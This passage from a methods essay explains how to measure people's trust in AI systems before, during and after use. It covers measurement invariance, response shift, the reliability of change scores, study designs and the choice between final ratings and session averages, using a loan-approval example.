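| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Speed and reliability form one group before use and two afterwards | Nothing yet, but the next step makes sense |
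| Metric | The loadings | Predictability has little to do with trust until people have seen some outputs | How trust relates to other things at each time |
| Scalar | The intercepts | People become stricter about "reliable" | Average trust |

A requirement doesn't hold if it makes the model fit clearly worse. A common rule of thumb is that the CFI, one of the measures of fit in the video study, should not fall by more than .01. The model should also let a person's errors on the same item at the two times correlate, because someone who misreads a statement once may well misread it again. With five answer options, researchers should use a version of the test for ordinal answers, which replaces each intercept with the points where people move from one option to the next.

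If only the reliability item's intercept changes between the two times, the researcher can still compare trust by letting that intercept differ and estimating the change from the other items. Reporting the ordinary average with and without the reliability item is also worthwhile.

However, the test can't detect a change in people's standards that affects every item equally. It detects a changed intercept by comparing items with each other, so it can detect a 0.4 fall in the reliability rating if the other ratings don't change. If people become harder to impress in general and every rating falls by 0.4, the result looks just like a real fall in trust. Passing the test therefore makes a comparison more credible but can't prove that people's standards stayed the same.

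### Has anyone tested trust scales this way?

Few researchers seem to have tested whether a trust scale works the same way before and after people use a system, and neither Hoffman scale appears to have been tested this way. The closest evidence comes from Cui, Zhuang and colleagues' *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024). They wrote 21 items to cover three parts of trust in Lee and See's theory: how well a system performs, how it works (process) and what its makers intended (purpose).

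When 326 people rated a highly automated car that none of them had used, the performance and process items merged, leaving two groups of items instead of three. The same happened when 300 other people rated a less automated car, which most of them had not used. But when those 300 rated phone navigation, which nearly all had used, the items formed three groups. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend separate questionnaires, with 14 items for people new to a system and 11 for people who have used it. Only eight items appear in both, so the two totals are not comparable.

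People plausibly can't separate how well a system performs from how it works until they have used it. But the study compared unfamiliar cars with familiar phone navigation, so the difference may come from the systems rather than from experience. The three groups of items also matched the theory only roughly. One item on understanding the system was grouped with the items on faith and good intentions, and one on the system's purpose was grouped with the items on process.

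A better test would give the same people the same items about the same system before and after they use it. Researchers could also randomly vary whether the system makes noticeable mistakes, to see whether those mistakes change how people interpret the items.

Even if a scale passes, its average can hide different trends among its items. Ning (2026) measured 40 people's trust in a social robot at three times. Cognitive trust (beliefs about competence) developed early, while affective trust, which is more emotional, developed gradually. If trust in AI advice develops similarly, an early rise on the XAI trust scale might come mostly from the items on reliability and predictability, and a later rise from the item on liking to use the tool. This small study of a social robot is weak evidence for that, but it is a good reason to plot each item over time.

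### Response shift and ratings from memory

Quality-of-life researchers use the term response shift for the same problem in patients, who may judge their health by new standards after living with an illness. A patient's standard can become stricter or looser, the qualities that matter most can change, or the patient can form a new idea of what the question is about. In the model above, these correspond roughly to changes in the items' intercepts, loadings and grouping.

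One remedy is a retrospective pre-use rating. After using the system, people rate it twice, once as they see it now and once as they think they saw it before they started. The hope is that they apply the same standard to both. For the loan officers, the results might be:

| Rating of reliability | Average |
|---|---|
| Given before use | 3.8 |
| Given after use, about the system now | 3.4 |
| Given after use, about their view before use | 3.4 |

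The two ratings given after use show no change in trust, which suggests that the fall from 3.8 came from a stricter standard.

Bad memory can produce the same numbers. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out believe it was more likely all along. An officer who has seen the system fail may recall doubts they never had. The remembered rating would then be too low even if the officer's standard hadn't changed. Other people may assume that practice taught them something and exaggerate how much their opinion changed. A retrospective rating is therefore useful alongside a real pre-use rating but a poor replacement for it.

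Researchers can also ask about the standard directly, by asking people before and after use what share of decisions a "very reliable" loan system would get right. If the average answer rises from 85% to 95%, people have become stricter. Researchers can get a second measure, which depends less on the meaning of "reliable", by asking how many of the next 20 decisions this system will get right.

### How reliable is a change score?

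Subtracting a person's first rating from their second removes whatever stayed the same, including most of the stable differences between people. But the random error in both ratings remains, so a change score is usually less reliable than either rating. If both ratings have the same reliability and the same spread, and their errors are unrelated:

reliability of change = (reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation),

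where the correlation is between the first and second ratings. With a reliability of 0.86 at both times and a correlation of 0.60, the result is 0.26 / 0.40, or 0.65.

| Correlation between the two ratings | Reliability of change |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 |

A low figure means the scores are bad at showing who changed more than whom, though they may still show the average change well. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 and correlate at 0.60, one person's score would have to change by about 0.73 points for random error to be an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. For the average of 100 people, a change of about 0.12 would be statistically significant. Researchers can therefore detect a rise in a group's average trust from a much smaller change than they would need to tell which members trust the system more.

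Using alpha as the reliability can make change scores look more reliable than they are, because alpha doesn't count a passing mood as error. Cui and colleagues had 94 people rate two systems they had never used, then rate them again about a month later. Alpha was 0.89, but the two totals correlated at only 0.75. If their trust had not really changed, 0.75 is the better estimate of reliability for comparing ratings a month apart. Using 0.75 instead of 0.86 in the example above would cut the reliability of change from 0.65 to 0.38.

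The correlation is also worth reporting because it shows how well earlier ratings predict later ones. In *Acceptance and Trust*, the published figures imply that the 31 drivers' trust ratings before and after their first drive correlated at only about 0.2, so the earlier ratings were a poor guide to who would trust the car most afterwards. The drive may have changed people's opinions a great deal, or the earlier ratings may have measured expectations that had little to do with later trust. The correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it is imprecise with so few drivers. The simple formula would not apply here either, because the spread of the ratings shrank.

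Change scores can also mislead researchers about sceptics. If the two sets of ratings have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.60, people who start one point below average will end up only 0.6 points below it on average, even if the group's average doesn't move. Likewise, people who start high will tend to fall. A researcher who splits users by their first rating could easily conclude that the system wins over sceptics and disappoints enthusiasts, though this pattern would appear anyway. To find out whether an explanation wins over sceptics, the researcher needs a comparison group of sceptics who did not see it.

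### Choosing a design

| Design | Question it answers | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| One rating at the end | How much do people trust the system now? | Trust gained through use with trust they already had |
| The same people before and after | How much did each person's rating change? | Changes in trust with new standards or the effect of answering twice |
| Different people assigned to each moment | How much does the average differ when nobody answers twice? | Changes in trust with new standards, and a few large changes with many small ones |
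| Short ratings during use, with the full scale midway and at the end | When did ratings change, and after which events? | The effect of the system with the effect of repeated questions |

A single rating at the end is enough for some experiments. If researchers randomly assign people to two kinds of explanation, the groups should start with similar trust, so a difference at the end is probably due to the explanations. Comparing groups at the same moment also avoids much of the problem of people's standards changing over time. If failures make everyone stricter by 0.4 points, both averages fall equally and the difference between them stays the same. But the comparison is distorted if one explanation makes people stricter than the other, for example by teaching them what a good system should do.

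Asking different people before and after use avoids repeating questions but takes many more participants. If each person's two ratings would correlate at 0.60, a study that asks 40 people twice estimates the average change about as precisely as one that asks 100 people before use and another 100 afterwards. Participants should agree to use the system before researchers assign them to a group. Otherwise the later group may contain only people who liked the system enough to continue, and trust will seem to have risen.

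When researchers have both an early and a late rating, they should decide in advance which one will test their hypothesis. Carragher and colleagues, for example, committed to using the ratings people gave before trying a face recognition system, and kept the later ratings for exploring how trust had changed.

Two ratings can't show how trust changed between them. In the cruise control study that Walker and colleagues describe, trust levelled off after the fifth of ten drives, but ratings taken only before the first drive and after the last would also have fitted a steady rise. Vereschak and colleagues advise making the interaction long enough to record several stages of trust.

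For 30 loan decisions, the schedule from *Measures for explainable AI* might look like this:

| Decisions completed | Items |
|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10, 20 and 25 | Feeling safe relying on the tool, and being wary of it |
| 15 and 30 | All eight trust items, starting with the same two |

This schedule needs 26 answers from each person, compared with 240 if they completed the full scale after every decision. It gives seven ratings for each of the two repeated items, and asking those two first each time keeps the other six items from influencing the ratings.

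When researchers collect ratings at fixed points, some people will answer straight after a failure and others after a run of successes, and the most recent case can have a large effect on the rating. In the experiment by Yang, Schemanske and Searle, a mistake by the system lowered trust more when the person's own final answer was also wrong. Researchers should therefore record how both the system and the person did in the case just before each rating.

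### Does repeated asking change the answers?

Asking about trust repeatedly could make people watch for mistakes they would otherwise have missed, or bore them into giving the same answer each time. McGrath and colleagues warn that a 12-item scale interrupts people's work with an AI and may influence it, which is why researchers usually save such scales for the end of a task or block. But their studies used vignettes and did not test for these effects.

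Direct evidence is scarce. Yang, Schemanske and Searle showed that frequent ratings are feasible. Their 75 participants did 40 memory tests with an automated aid. After each one, they rated their confidence in their own memory and moved a slider between "I don't trust it at all" and "I trust it completely". They also completed two longer trust questionnaires at the end. Everyone answered after every test, so there was no group to show how trust would have developed without the questions.

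Thinking aloud may affect participants' opinions more than using a slider does. Holliday and colleagues asked participants to keep explaining what they thought the system was doing and why. According to *Measures for explainable AI*, explaining something to oneself improves understanding, so this method may have changed the opinions it was meant to record.

To test whether questions during use affect the results, researchers can randomly assign some people to answer during use and others to answer only at the end. If both groups end with similar ratings and follow similar amounts of advice, the extra questions probably did little harm. With a standard deviation of 0.7, researchers need about 190 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. Signs of fatigue, such as answers that get faster and stop varying, are easier to check.

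### Are single items good enough?

A single item interrupts people least, but it contains more random error than a scale. If an eight-item scale has a reliability of 0.86, a typical item from it has a reliability of only about 0.43. Measures of change lose even more reliability. In the earlier example, the change in the full score had a reliability of 0.65, but the change in one item would have a reliability of about 0.19. Two single-item ratings per person are therefore a poor way to tell whether one person's trust changed more than another's.

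Single items work better for group averages and for long series. Random errors partly cancel out over 40 ratings from the same person, but errors caused by the item's own peculiarities don't. For example, if someone thinks "trust" is the wrong word for a machine, that will affect all 40 ratings.

Many researchers write their own single items, which makes results hard to compare between studies. McGrath and colleagues repeat Kohn and colleagues' advice to take items from a tested scale instead. McGrath and colleagues' three-item short form is one way to do this.

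The wording also has to make sense each time the question is asked. Holliday and colleagues asked people whether they trusted the system to help with "the remaining segments of the transcript". This makes sense even before the system has done anything, which is an advantage over "The tool is reliable". But fewer segments remain each time, so someone might agree more readily near the end because less can still go wrong. Asking about "the next ten segments" would keep the number of segments the same each time.

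### The final rating or the whole session?

Two people can reach the same final rating by opposite paths. Here are invented ratings from two loan officers, on a slider from 0 to 100, at five equally spaced points:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Average over the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Officer B | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 80 |

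Officer A has been gaining trust in the system and officer B has been losing it, and B trusted it twice as much as A on average. Both would still get the same trust score on a questionnaire given at the end.

Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) argue for using the whole series of ratings in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*. They define "trust of entirety" as trust across a person's whole experience with a system, and find that the average area under the trust curve measures it better than a rating after the experiment. To calculate this area, a researcher averages each pair of neighbouring ratings, multiplies each average by the number of cases between the two ratings, adds up the results and divides by the total number of cases.

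When ratings are equally spaced in time, the area method usually gives a result close to the ordinary average. The choice of method matters more when the spacing is uneven. Suppose someone rates their trust at 20 before the first case, 60 after it, and 60 after the fifteenth. The ordinary average is 47, but the area method gives 59 because the person's trust stayed at 60 for 14 of the 15 cases.

The finding doesn't make the final rating a bad measure of trust. An average has a natural advantage if the aim is to describe the whole session. But a bank that wants to know whether officers would accept the system tomorrow should care more about their final ratings, and for officer A the average of 40 would be out of date. The average can also hide as much as the final rating does, since an officer whose rating fell from 60 to 20 would have the same average as officer A.

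It is therefore best to report the final rating and the session average, and to plot each person's ratings over time next to the system's record. If the system made all its mistakes in the second half of the session, officer B's falling trust was sensible, and officer A came to trust the system more as it got worse.
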